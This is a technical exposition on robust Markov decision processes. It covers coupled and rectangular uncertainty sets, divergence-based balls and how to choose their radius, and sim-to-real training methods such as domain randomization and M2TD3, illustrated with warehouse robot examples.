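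In the usual version, the features are never negative and add up to 1, which gives the same formula as a factor set with φ in place of u. Because rewards in a linear MDP depend only on the state and action, the argument about jams also applies here, and the ties do not make the worst case any milder. The designer gains a method that scales with d instead of the number of states, but the known features must describe how every environment in the set behaves. If a new site has a hazard that no feature captures, no choice of the μᵢ can represent it.

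### Limits on the number of deviations

Another approach limits how many things can go wrong. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, start from a rectangular set U around a nominal model P̂ and keep only some of its members:

U_D = { P in U : P differs from P̂ in at most D states }.

When D = 0, the set contains only the nominal model, and when D equals the number of states, it is the full rectangular set. Values in between exclude environments in which every state is at its worst at once.

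To choose D, Mannor and colleagues assume that states deviate independently of each other and bound the number that do. If 20 states each deviate with probability 0.05, their formula gives a bound of 5.9 with 99% confidence, so D = 5 is enough. Statistical independence matters here, unlike in a rectangular set, because a deviation count protects against a few separate faults but can fail when many faults share a cause. If a single storm changes all 20 states on 5% of trips, a set with D = 5 omits the environment the agent faces on those trips.

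Mannor and colleagues study two versions. If the adversary fixes the deviating states at the start and the agent never learns which they are, the problem is NP-hard, even when the probabilities at each state can vary only along a line segment. In the adaptive version, D limits the number of steps at which the kernel deviates, and the agent observes each deviation after it happens. This version is tractable because the remaining budget d can become part of the state. With t for the step, and

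Q(p, d) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′) Vₜ₊₁(s′, d),

the update for d ≥ 1 is

Vₜ(s, d) = max over a of min { Q(P̂(· | s, a), d), min over p in U(s, a) of Q(p, d − 1) }.

The adversary either keeps the nominal model or uses one of its d remaining units to pick a worse one. Once d reaches zero, only the nominal model remains. Solving the problem requires D + 1 copies of each state, which adds little computation if D is small.

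This solution requires the agent to know how much of the budget the adversary has used. Grand-Clément calls this a significant departure from the usual model, in which the agent sees states and actions but not the underlying probabilities. Mannor and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable when an outside signal reveals the deviation, such as a storm that a helicopter pilot can see, or when the deviation produces outcomes that would be very unusual under the nominal model.

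Their simulation is of the second type. A shop with room for 20 items orders stock every day for 100 days. On a normal day the number of customers follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10, and on a rush day exactly 20 arrive. Only about one normal day in 500 has exactly 20 customers, so the shop can usually recognize a rush. In 100,000 simulated runs at each of three rush probabilities, a policy with a suitable budget, such as the expected number of rushes, performed about as well as the optimal policy for a known rush probability. Policies that ignored rushes or prepared for one every day did worse.

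The warehouse ramp is a harder case. If the chance of a successful crossing falls from 0.995 to 0.98, a success is almost as likely as before, so the robot learns very little from one crossing and cannot keep the count that its policy needs. Mannor and colleagues suggest counting suspicious events and allowing the adversary one or two extra deviations, but this works only if most deviations look suspicious.

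The shift must also be brief. A gust or a person stepping into the corridor may affect a step or two, while a broken motor affects every step until someone repairs it. With D = 5, the adaptive set contains only environments in which the motor recovers after at most five affected steps. Mannor and colleagues extend the model to deviations of different sizes, so a small one uses only a fraction of a unit. That helps when the environment is always slightly off and occasionally far off, but a large, lasting fault still uses up the budget.

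In 2016 the same authors generalized deviation counts to k-rectangular sets. Take any group of states that the agent has not visited yet. The adversary's choices elsewhere determine which choices it still has in the group. A set is k-rectangular if, for every such group, at most k different sets of remaining choices can arise:

number of distinct sets { P_G : P in U, P agrees with the choices made so far } ≤ k for every group G,

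where P_G is the part of the kernel that belongs to G. An s-rectangular set has k = 1, because choices elsewhere never matter, and a deviation limit of D gives k = D + 1. The drone's two steady winds give k = 3, since the drone may know nothing about the wind, know that it had a tailwind, or know that it had a headwind.

The solution method labels each state with the remaining choices, which multiplies the number of states by at most k. Grand-Clément notes that the agent must again observe the adversary's past choices, that some natural sets have a very large k, and that the theory covers only tasks with a fixed number of steps in which the agent visits each state at most once. It is unclear how to extend the theory to tasks without a fixed end.

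### One budget for the whole kernel

A designer can also limit the total size of the changes without counting them. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use

U = { P : ‖P − P̂‖ ≤ β, every row of P adds up to 1 },

where the norm measures the change in the whole table, for example by its Euclidean length. A large change at one state leaves less of the budget for the others. They require β to be small enough that no probability in the set becomes negative. Taken literally, this excludes any nominal model with a transition of probability zero, which is awkward for a robot that can reach only neighbouring positions in one step.

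Kumar and colleagues argue for the shared budget on geometric grounds. With the Euclidean norm, the set is a ball, and its rectangular extension is closer to a cube around the ball. In high dimensions, almost all of a cube's volume lies outside the ball, near the corners, where every coordinate has a large error at once. They consider such environments very unlikely. The extension affects returns less than it affects volume, but the effect can still be large. Suppose a policy visits 100 states equally often and a change of a given size does the same harm in each. For small β, the adversary causes about ten times as much loss over the extension, because it can make a change of size β at every state instead of β/10.

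The argument is convincing for separate estimation errors, which rarely all point in the bad direction. But changes at deployment often have a common cause. A weak battery makes every movement a little less reliable, which puts the real environment near a corner. If 100 rows each change by δ, the total Euclidean change is 10δ, so the designer needs a shared budget of β = 10δ to include it. The same set then lets the adversary change a single row by the full 10δ, so the robot also prepares for a movement ten times as far from the simulator as any real one.

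Kumar and colleagues show that the earlier proof of NP-hardness does not cover these sets, because it relies on a set with many separate constraints. This leaves open whether an efficient exact method exists. They do find that the worst kernel has a simple form,

P = P̂ − b kᵀ,

where b gives the amount of change at each state and action and k gives its direction, the same everywhere. To find the resulting loss, their algorithm guesses a value, tests whether it is too high or too low, and halves the range of possible values each time.

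Each test contains another maximization, which their algorithm solves only approximately. For the Euclidean norm, it uses an eigenvector-based method whose running time grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs. In experiments with eight actions, this method found much larger losses than random sampling in the same time. A general-purpose optimizer did slightly better on average but sometimes got stuck at poor solutions. If the approximate maximum is too low, the algorithm underestimates the loss and reports a guarantee that is too high.

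### A few shared parameters

Often the designer knows why states change together, because their probabilities depend on the same physical quantities. A parametric MDP writes each transition probability as a formula in a few unknown parameters θ. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, give the example of a Mars rover that communicates through two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, a message gets through with probability

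v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the unknown reliabilities of the channels and the coefficients v₁ and v₂ are known for that position. A bad channel affects many positions at once, but by different amounts. Of the sets in this section, this one comes closest to a fixed physical cause with effects across the whole task.

The parameters' range comes from data. Schnitzer and colleagues first compute a confidence interval from l to u for each formula f, using all the transitions that share it. They then keep the parameter values that satisfy every interval:

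U = { θ : l_f ≤ f(θ) ≤ u_f for every formula f }.

The uncertainty set contains one kernel for each θ in U. Observations at one position can narrow the range of possible probabilities at others, including positions the rover has never visited.

Because exact solutions are so hard to compute for coupled sets, Schnitzer and colleagues replace this one with larger rectangular sets. The tightest is its sa-rectangular extension. Another, which is easier to compute, uses the lowest and highest values of each formula over U as its intervals. Both contain the original set, so guarantees that hold for either also hold for the original.

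They compared these sets on data from 100,000 simulated runs, at 99.9% confidence. For each set, they computed the lowest and highest possible value of the truly optimal policy. In a rover problem with 191,868 states, the ordinary intervals gave a range of 0 to 0.797 for the probability of success. The new intervals gave 0.488 to 0.515, and the running time rose only from 92 to 115 seconds. The computation for the tightest rectangular set did not finish within two hours. In a betting game with 13,500 states, the range for the expected winnings shrank from 14.4–65.3 to 25.8–28.7.

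The improved sets are still rectangular. As in the machine experiment, the gain comes from smaller marginals, and the final calculation ignores the ties that produced them. Keeping the ties would add little for the rover. The policy's true success probability is about 0.50, and no valid guarantee can exceed it, so solving the coupled set exactly could raise this policy's guarantee of 0.488 by only about 0.01. The drone shows that the gain from keeping the ties can be larger when one cause helps in some places and hurts in others.

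How the designer simplifies the parameter region also matters. Schnitzer and colleagues gave each parameter its own interval, which allows combinations that the data rule out. In one engagement problem, this produced a range of 16.6 to 5,422, much wider than the 38.4 to 49.3 from the ordinary intervals.

The method needs data from the environment where the robot will work, not from a simulator, and a real rover could hardly supply 100,000 runs. The formulas must also be right. If dust weakens the signal in some places and no formula includes dust, the true kernel may lie outside the set however much data there is. The region U offers a partial check, because wrong formulas may leave no parameter values that satisfy every interval. If the formulas are right and the confidence level is 99.9%, U is empty at most 0.1% of the time. An empty region is therefore strong evidence that the formulas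 are wrong, but a nonempty region does not prove them right.

### Searching for the worst kernel

For a coupled set with no special structure, the usual approach is a policy-gradient method that alternates between two steps. It searches for the kernel that is worst for the current policy, then changes the policy slightly to raise its return under that kernel.

Kumar and colleagues report an earlier result that such a method comes within ε of the best possible guarantee after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁴, even for coupled sets. The result assumes that an almost exact worst kernel is available at every step, but finding one is NP-hard for general coupled sets. For their own shared-budget sets, Kumar and colleagues replace this assumption with the halving algorithm and count about 1/ε⁸ steps in total. At ε = 0.1, that is 100 million steps instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors.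 The count also assumes that the algorithm solves the maximization inside each test exactly.

*Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda, 2026) describes other ways to search coupled sets. Langevin dynamics adds random noise to each step, which can help the search leave a kernel that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst in the set. The Frank–Wolfe method repeatedly moves towards the kernel that is worst under a linear approximation. It has a convergence guarantee for coupled sets, but with an additional factor in the rate.

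An unfinished search gives an upper bound on a policy's worst-case return, because any kernel it finds belongs to the set. The rectangular extension gives a lower bound. If the two bounds are close, the ties between states hardly matter for that policy and the rectangular calculation is good enough. If they are far apart, either the search has missed a bad environment or the extension has added an impossible one, and the designer can check whether any real environment could produce the extension's worst kernel.

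## How far from the simulator a set reaches

Most uncertainty sets, rectangular or coupled, are balls that contain every kernel within some distance of the nominal model. The designer chooses the distance measure and the radius. Some measures exclude certain real environments however large the radius.

For example, a wheeled robot crossing a patch of warehouse floor may have a 0.01 probability of slipping in the simulator but a 0.20 probability on the real floor, which is wet.

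### Four ways to measure the change

Write p̂ for the nominal distribution over next states after some action, and p for another distribution that might replace it. The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences, and total variation (TV) is half of that, which is the amount of probability that has to move:

‖p − p̂‖₁ = Σ |p(s′) − p̂(s′)|, TV(p, p̂) = ½ ‖p − p̂‖₁.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is an average logarithm of the ratio between the two, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural:

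KL(p‖p̂) = Σ p(s′) log[ p(s′) / p̂(s′) ].

The Pearson chi-squared divergence squares each difference and divides by the nominal probability, so changes to rare events weigh heavily:

χ²(p‖p̂) = Σ (p(s′) − p̂(s′))² / p̂(s′).

The Wasserstein distance treats probability like sand that someone has to carry from one place to another:

W(p, p̂) = min over κ of Σ κ(x, y) d(x, y).

κ(x, y) is the amount of probability moved from x to y, and d(x, y) is the designer's chosen distance between states, such as metres along the floor. In the table, a robot that slips ends up 1 m from where it should be.

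| Measure | Slip probability rises from 0.01 to 0.20 | Slip probability rises from 0 to 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Total variation | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.43 nats | infinite |
| Chi-squared | 3.65 | infinite |
| Wasserstein | 0.19 m | 0.20 m |

A radius of 0.2 therefore allows different amounts of shift under different measures. Under KL, the amount also varies from state to state. A KL radius of 0.43 nats allows a slip probability of 0.01 to rise to 0.20 and one of 0.50 to rise to 0.93, but one of 0.0001 can rise only to 0.076. A TV radius of 0.19 allows each of these probabilities to rise by at most 0.19.

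### What the adversary does with the radius

For these balls, convex duality turns the minimum inside the robust update into a search over a single number. Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*, give the exact formula for each measure. Let v be the value of the next state, ρ the radius and E the average under p̂, and let (x)₊ be x when x is positive and zero otherwise. The worst cases are:

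TV: max over τ of { E[min(v, τ)] − ρ(τ − min v) }

KL: max over η ≥ 0 of { −η log E[exp(−v/η)] − ηρ }

χ²: max over τ of { τ − √( (1 + ρ) E[(τ − v)₊²] ) }

Wasserstein: max over η ≥ 0 of { E[ min over y of (v(y) + η d(z, y)) ] − ηρ }

In the last formula, z is the next state under the nominal model. At η = 0, the KL formula gives the lowest value among the outcomes the simulator can produce.

The TV adversary, like the L1 adversary described earlier, moves probability from the best outcomes to the worst state in the whole model. The KL adversary can only reweight the simulator's own outcomes, increasing the share of the bad ones, and the chi-squared adversary does the same. *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2024) writes the chi-squared worst case as a mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, after capping the highest values. The Wasserstein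 adversary moves each outcome to a worse place nearby, and each move uses up the set's radius in proportion to its distance. A survey, *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), credits Yang (2017) with reducing the Wasserstein problem to a finite convex program when the nominal model has finitely many outcomes.

Suppose reaching the far side of the patch is worth 1, slipping is worth 0.5 because it wastes time, and driving into a charging station is worth 0 because it breaks the robot. The station is 1.5 m from the far side and 1 m from where a slipping robot ends up, and the simulator never produces a collision with it. The crossing is worth 0.995 on average in the simulator and 0.90 on the wet floor.

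If each ball has the smallest radius that includes the wet floor, the worst case in the KL and chi-squared balls is the wet floor itself, at 0.90. The worst case in the TV ball is 0.805, because the adversary can move 0.19 of the probability directly into the charging station. In the Wasserstein ball, the adversary can move only 0.127 because the station is farther away, so the worst case is 0.868.

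The lower figures are too cautious only if a wet floor cannot send the robot into the station. But the TV adversary can also move the robot to the far end of the warehouse in one step, which is physically impossible. The Wasserstein adversary can move it to the other side of a shelf, because straight-line distance ignores the shelf.

### Events that the simulator never produces

If p̂ gives an event probability zero and p does not, KL(p‖p̂) is infinite. A KL ball around the simulator therefore excludes every distribution under which such an event can happen, whatever its radius, and so does a chi-squared ball. Some simulators, such as a physics engine without added noise, predict a single next state with certainty. The KL ball then contains only the simulator, as *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out, so increasing the radius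 gives no protection.

A large KL radius makes the policy extremely cautious about events that the simulator does produce. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian et al., 2026) proves that the problem stops changing once the radius reaches log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest positive probability in the nominal model. If p_min is 0.01, that radius is 4.6 nats. The adversary can then give probability 1 to any outcome that the nominal model allows, so the agent plans for the worst path through the simulator.

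Sampling can remove further events. If a simulator produces a jam once in 10,000 crossings, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 simulated crossings contain no jam. The estimated probability is then zero, and a KL ball around the estimate excludes jams. In the worst-path regime, Wang and colleagues find that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/p_min, which is roughly the number needed to observe the rarest event.

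One remedy is to reverse the order of the divergence. If the simulator never slips, KL(p̂‖p) for the wet floor is log(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats. But the reversed ball excludes any environment that rules out an outcome the simulator can produce. If a door opens half the time in the simulator but is locked in the real warehouse, the divergence is infinite. The designer can instead assign a small probability to every possible event, but the smaller that probability is, the larger the radius must be. Reaching a slip probability of 0.20 from a nominal 0.0001 takes a radius of 1.34 nats.

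L1 balls can include events that never occur in the simulator, though some designers forbid this. *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (2025) describes a family of norm-based sets that add this restriction to weaken the adversary. The restriction stops the adversary from moving the robot across the warehouse in one step, but it also rules out events like the pallet that trapped the robot in the corridor.

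Small errors in position cause a different problem. Suppose a noise-free simulator predicts that the robot stops at 1.00 m, but the real robot stops at 1.01 m. The two distributions share no outcome, so the L1 distance is 2, its maximum, and the KL divergence is infinite. The Wasserstein distance is only 1 cm. It is the only one of the four measures that is small whenever the predicted and real outcomes are close, which suits robots whose states are positions and speeds.

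The set's reach then depends on how d measures distance. If d measures only position, a broken gearbox is at distance zero from a working one, so the adversary can break it without using any of the distance it is allowed. If d assigns a breakdown a large distance, the adversary can hardly cause one within that limit. The designer has to decide how many centimetres of position error to treat as equivalent to a broken gearbox.

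### Sampling error and real change

A radius can cover sampling error, the difference between a simulator and an estimate of it from finitely many samples. It can also cover real change, the difference between the simulator and the world. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) notes that the appropriate radius depends on which the designer intends to cover.

For sampling error, statistics supplies a number. *Privacy with Estimation Guarantees* (2017) restates a bound by Weissman and coauthors. For two outcomes and n independent samples, the probability of an L1 error of at least ε is at most 2 exp(−nε²/2). With 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, this gives

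ε = √(2 ln 40 / 10,000) ≈ 0.027.

The wet floor is at 0.38, fourteen times as far away. The mismatch is even larger in KL divergence. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) quotes a bound of 2 exp(−nε) for two outcomes, which gives a radius of 0.00037 nats. The bound puts the estimate first in the divergence. With the simulator first, the wet floor is 0.18 nats away, almost 500 times that radius.

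With only 51 samples, the L1 radius would have been 0.38, making the ball about large enough to include the wet floor by accident. More simulated crossings would then shrink the ball until it excluded the wet floor.

Huang and colleagues fit a model to recorded transitions and analyse its statistical error separately from the radius. They call the radius "a model parameter", not a claim that the ball covers the true nominal distribution. This leaves open how large the radius should be.

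### One radius for every state

Suppose the robot's route crosses 20 patches and the whole floor is wet. The robot slips about four times per trip instead of once every five trips. A slip delays the robot but does no damage, so it always arrives. A rectangular TV set needs a radius of 0.19 at every patch to include this floor.

That set also contains every mixture of wet and dry patches. Unlike the mixed winds that the drone faced, these mixtures don't make the worst case unrealistic. Slipping is bad everywhere, so the worst pattern has every patch wet, which is also the real pattern.

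The set also allows other changes of the same size, and these weaken the guarantee. If the robot can break down, the adversary can make it do so with probability 0.19 at each patch. The guaranteed probability of finishing the route is then 0.81²⁰, or 1.5%, although no robot breaks down on the real floor.

The designer may respond by cutting the radius. A guarantee that the robot finishes 90% of its trips requires a radius of at most about 0.005. The highest slip probability in the set is then about 0.015, so the set no longer includes the wet floor. In this example, no single TV radius both includes the real floor and gives a useful guarantee.

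A KL ball avoids the problem if the simulator has no breakdowns at all. But if the robot breaks down in one of every 10,000 simulated crossings, a radius of 0.43 nats allows a breakdown probability of 7.6% at every patch, and the guarantee for the route falls to 21%.

The radius can differ between states and actions. Massas and Indelman (2026), in *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, define their rectangular sets with a separate radius for each state and action. Grand-Clément suggests adjusting the radius to the number of times each transition has been observed. Separate radii help if the designer knows that the simulator is accurate in the corridor and poor on the ramp, but not if the floor is wet everywhere, because every patch then needs the large radius. Kumar and colleagues show that their shared budget amounts to a union of rectangular sets, one for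 each way of dividing the budget among states and actions. A floor that is wet everywhere still needs a large total budget, as the weak battery does.

The designer knows that slipping may become more common and that breakdowns will not, but a distance cannot encode this knowledge. Restricting the set to changes in the slip probability solves the problem in this example, provided that only that probability changes in deployment.

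### How designers choose a radius

Theoretical papers often fix the radius by assumption. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) assumes a known bound on the distance between the true and the estimated model. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) uses a TV radius of 1/3 in a constructed problem with six states and tests the policies in that problem's worst-case environment. Such a test can show that an algorithm works when the set is right, but not that the set is realistic. In *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2025) observe that the literature tends to leave out how much power to give the adversary.

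Another way to choose the radius is to try many values. *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025) varies it from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁴ in a simulated control problem. As the radius grows, performance under the true distribution improves at first, but then several of the controllers become too cautious and perform worse. Outside a simulation, nobody knows the true distribution or can compute the best radius from it, so the paper recommends approximating the best radius with held-out data or cross-validation.

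Held-out data help in choosing the radius only if they come from the deployment environment. If a designer holds back a fifth of the simulated crossings, the slip probability in them is still 0.01, and validation will favour a small radius. Even a few dozen crossings of the real floor would be more informative.

Two 2026 papers on robust optimization, neither specific to robots, calibrate the radius against observed errors. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) selects the radius by how often the robust guarantee holds on validation data. If no candidate reaches the target, the procedure keeps doubling the largest one, if necessary until the ball contains every distribution. It does this because a cap that shrinks as the sample grows could exclude a model error that persists, as in the wet floor example. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity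 Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) varies the radius with the situation by training a model to predict a high quantile of the forecast error. A robot could use a larger radius when its humidity sensor gives a high reading, but only if its training data include wet floors.

### Sets built from records of the real system

If the data come from the place where the robot will work, sampling error is the main thing the radius has to cover. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, study this case, in which the designer has a fixed log and no simulator. The standard L1 radius for a state-action pair with n observations is

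√( (2/n) log(S A 2^S / δ) ),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and 1 − δ is the confidence level. With 100 states, four actions, 10,000 observations of each pair and 95% confidence, the radius is 0.125.

Petrik and Russell argue that such sets are too cautious because they protect every policy and every value function, while the designer needs a guarantee only for the policy the robot will use. If the designer knew the order of the states by value in advance, a radius of 0.052 would be enough in the same example. Their method starts from a Bayesian model, which can include prior knowledge, and enlarges the set only until it is safe for the value function of the resulting policy.

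These bounds assume that a pair's recorded outcomes are independent draws. A robot's log is usually one long trajectory, in which each state depends on the one before. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a set from a single trajectory of this kind. For a process without actions, their distance between the recorded transition frequencies P̃ and a candidate kernel P is

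Σ μ̃(s) KL( P̃(· | s) ‖ P(· | s) ),

where μ̃(s) is the share of the record spent in state s. The version with actions is similar.

The weights μ̃(s) make the set wider at states the robot has visited less often. Transitions at a state that makes up 0.1% of the record can deviate by up to a thousand times the overall radius. Because the record is the first argument of the divergence, the set can include transitions the robot has never experienced.

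The chance of disappointment, meaning that the true average reward falls below the guarantee, shrinks exponentially with the length of the record, at a rate equal to the radius. For a record of 10,000 steps, a 5% chance of disappointment requires a radius of about 0.0003, ignoring slower-changing factors. Li and colleagues prove that, for long records, no other method with the same rate of disappointment gives a less cautious estimate. Because one budget covers all states, the set is coupled, which makes the worst kernel hard to compute. The running time of their search for it grows exponentially with the number of states and actions, although the search performed well on standard test problems.

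The method corrects for a trajectory that comes from a different policy than the one under evaluation, but not for a change in the kernel. A log from a dry month gives a tight set around the dry floor's kernel, and the wet floor's kernel may be as far outside that set as it was outside the simulator's set.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* builds the set by mixing several kernels, such as one for each pattern of customer demand, instead of using a radius. The set is small when the kernels are alike and large when they differ. A designer with logs from dry, dusty and wet floors could do the same. The set would include the wet floor without adding breakdowns, but it would exclude any floor more slippery than those in the logs.

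### Measuring the gap between simulator and robot

The most direct way to choose a radius is to measure how far the simulator is from the robot. Aljalbout and colleagues average the gap in perception over the states that occur in reality. That average can be too small to use as a radius. If the L1 gap is 0.38 on 5% of the floor and zero elsewhere, the average is 0.019, and a rectangular set with that radius excludes the real floor.

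Control engineers have developed a more detailed measure, the simulation-gap function, which is a bound on the model's error that varies with the robot's state and the command. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024) estimate this function in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* and test it on a pendulum and a small wheeled robot, but with a detailed simulator in place of the real machine. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) also uses high-fidelity simulators to represent the real system. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) extends the idea to random disturbances, with a separate bound for each state variable.

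*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) compares a four-legged robot with a unicycle model, which can only drive forward and turn. The method uses observed differences between the two to calculate an upper bound on the gap that holds with at least some minimum probability.

These gaps are distances between states, so they translate most naturally into Wasserstein radii. If the real robot always lands within 2 cm of the model's prediction, the Wasserstein distance is at most 2 cm. A bound that holds only 95% of the time is much weaker, because in a warehouse 20 m across, the other 5% of outcomes could increase the distance by as much as 1 m unless the designer also limits how far the robot can travel in one step.

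No published study seems to measure the distance between a simulator and a real robot and compare it with the radius of a robust MDP. The distance would not be hard to measure for a single patch of floor. If the robot slips in 20 of 100 real crossings, the bound for two outcomes puts the L1 distance from the simulator between 0.11 and 0.65, with 95% confidence. Even the lower end is four times the radius calculated from 10,000 simulated crossings. A full set would require such a measurement for every state and action, or a reason to believe that different patches of floor are alike.

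## Sets drawn in simulator parameters

A radius large enough to include the wet floor also included breakdowns at every patch, because both changes count the same toward the distance. Robotics engineers usually avoid this problem by varying physical quantities in the simulator, such as friction, mass or motor strength, instead of drawing a ball around the simulator's kernel. Lowering the simulated friction makes slips more common without breaking the gearbox.

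Write ω for a list of parameter values and Ω for the values that the designer allows. The simulator turns each ω into a full kernel P_ω, so the uncertainty set is

U = { P_ω : ω in Ω }.

This set is coupled, because one ω fixes the rows for every state and action. If the ramp is slippery, so is the corridor. As with the drone's wind, the coupling matters when one value helps in some states and hurts in others. Low friction makes a ramp harder to climb but a crate easier to push, so no single friction value is worst in every state.

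A set defined by simulator parameters can still contain impossible environments, because designers usually give each parameter a separate range. For *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026), Ren, Wang and colleagues trained a robot arm to catch balls on a flat plate. They sampled the static and dynamic friction coefficients from the same range, 0 to 0.1. If they sampled the two independently, about half of the simulated balls took more force to keep sliding than to start sliding, which is rarely true of real materials.

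### Averages, worst cases and opponents

Domain randomization draws new simulator parameters ω for each training episode and maximizes the average return. Engineers first randomized images and shapes, and later the dynamics. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) presents M2TD3, an algorithm that instead maximizes the return under the worst ω in Ω. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) presents a method between the average and worst cases. It starts with K simulators that have different parameters and weights ρ, and an adversary may shift weight towards the simulators where the policy does badly, up to a KL limit κ.

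In other methods, an opponent acts during the episode. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL; Pinto et al., 2017) trains a second policy that pushes the robot with external forces. In the action-robust model of Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), the opponent's action replaces the robot's with probability α.

| Method | Objective | When the environment can change |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | max over π of the average of R(π, P_ω), with ω drawn from ρ | Between episodes |
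| Reweighted simulators | max over π of min over w of Σₖ wₖ R(π, Pₖ), with KL(w‖ρ) ≤ κ | Between episodes |
| M2TD3 | max over π of min over ω in Ω of R(π, P_ω) | Between episodes |
| RARL | max over π of min over ν of R(π, ν), where ν picks a force | At every step |
| Action-robust | max over π of min over ν of R(π, ν), where ν picks a replacement action | At every step |

The last two sets are rectangular, because the opponent may choose a new force or action in each state. The action-robust kernels have the form

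P(· | s, a) = (1 − α) P̂(· | s, a) + α P̂(· | s, b_s),

where b_s is the opponent's action in state s. They can represent a motor that sometimes carries out the wrong command. They cannot represent ice, on which every command has a new outcome, because the simulator already produces each of their outcomes for some action in that state. The RARL opponent can push steadily downwards, which resembles an extra load, but it can also reverse its push whenever that does the most harm. Few real loads behave like that.

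### Training against the worst parameters

M2TD3 trains two neural networks. The policy π sees only the state. The critic Q(s, a, ω) estimates the return from a state and action when the parameters are ω. The algorithm also keeps a short list of candidates for the worst ω. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw ω at the start of an episode and keep it fixed until the episode ends.
2. At each time step, let the robot act with some random exploration, and store the state, action, reward, next state and ω.
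3. Take a random batch of stored steps and move Q(s, a, ω) towards r + γQ(s′, π(s′), ω).
4. Every few time steps, average Q(s, π(s), ω̂) over the batch for each candidate ω̂ and find the candidate with the lowest average. Change the policy slightly to raise that average, and change the candidate slightly to lower it.
5. Replace any candidate that is very close to another or is hardly ever the lowest.
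6. Draw the next episode's ω near one of the candidates. Early in training, draw it from the whole of Ω instead, so that the critic learns about every setting.

Tanabe and colleagues tested this on 19 simulated tasks, such as walking and balancing, with one to three uncertain parameters each. They trained every policy ten times and evaluated it at ten evenly spaced values of each parameter. M2TD3 had a better worst case than domain randomization on 13 tasks, while domain randomization had the better average on 13. In one task with a four-legged robot, M2TD3 raised the worst-case return from 1,640 to 4,130 and lowered the average from 6,320 to 5,440. Domain randomization had the better worst case on the other six tasks, even though it does not optimize for it. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that training for the worst case is less stable.

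M2TD3 also has to find the worst setting, and a candidate can get stuck at one that is worse only than nearby settings. On a pole-balancing task, the worst-case return rose from 577 with one candidate to 822 with five and 907 with ten, with standard errors of roughly 90 to 130.

An adapted version of RARL, in which the opponent chose ω, did far worse on most tasks. Tanabe and colleagues attribute this to its training method, which alternates between the two sides, improving one while the other stays fixed. This can fail even on simple problems. Suppose the designer chooses x to raise y² − x² + 3xy and the adversary chooses y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. But if the designer starts at x = 1, the adversary's best reply is y = −1.5, the designer's best reply to that is x = −2.25, and the values keep growing in magnitude. M2TD3 avoids this by moving both sides a little at a time.

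### When the parameter may change

A small change to the third step of the loop alters the uncertainty set. An earlier method called M3DDPG moves the critic towards

r + γ min over ω′ of Q(s′, π(s′), ω′),

so the adversary may pick a new parameter at every step. The floor can then be slippery on the ramp and rough under the crate a moment later. Some coupling remains, because each single step still uses one friction value for the whole robot, but the friction no longer has to stay the same from one step to the next. If the adversary sees the state before it picks, the worst case for a memoryless policy is the one over the s-rectangular extension, as described earlier.

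Tanabe and colleagues compared M3DDPG with a version of their own method built on the same algorithm. Their version, which kept ω fixed, had the better worst case on 17 of 19 tasks, scoring 2,240 against −130 in one running task. The methods also differ in how they search for the worst setting, and the tests held ω fixed during each episode, so the results do not show which would do better on a floor that changes during an episode.

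The timing matters just as much when a simulator draws ω at random. Suppose a robot must push a crate onto a marked spot. On a slippery floor only a light push works, and on a rough floor only a hard one. After a failure, the robot fetches the crate and tries again. Success is worth 1, multiplied by 0.9 for each failed attempt. The two floors are equally likely, except in the last column, where an adversary who has seen all earlier pushes picks the floor before each new push.

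| Plan | Floor drawn once, average | Floor drawn once, worst case | Floor redrawn before every push, average | Floor re-picked by an adversary, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always push lightly | 0.50 | 0 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Choose at random every time | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Choose at random, then switch after each failure | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

If the simulator redraws the floor before every push, each push works half the time whatever the robot does, so the three plans look equally good. Training may well settle on the light push, which never succeeds on a rough floor. If the simulator instead draws the floor once per episode, the robot can tell from a failed push which floor it is on, and the plan that switches does best.

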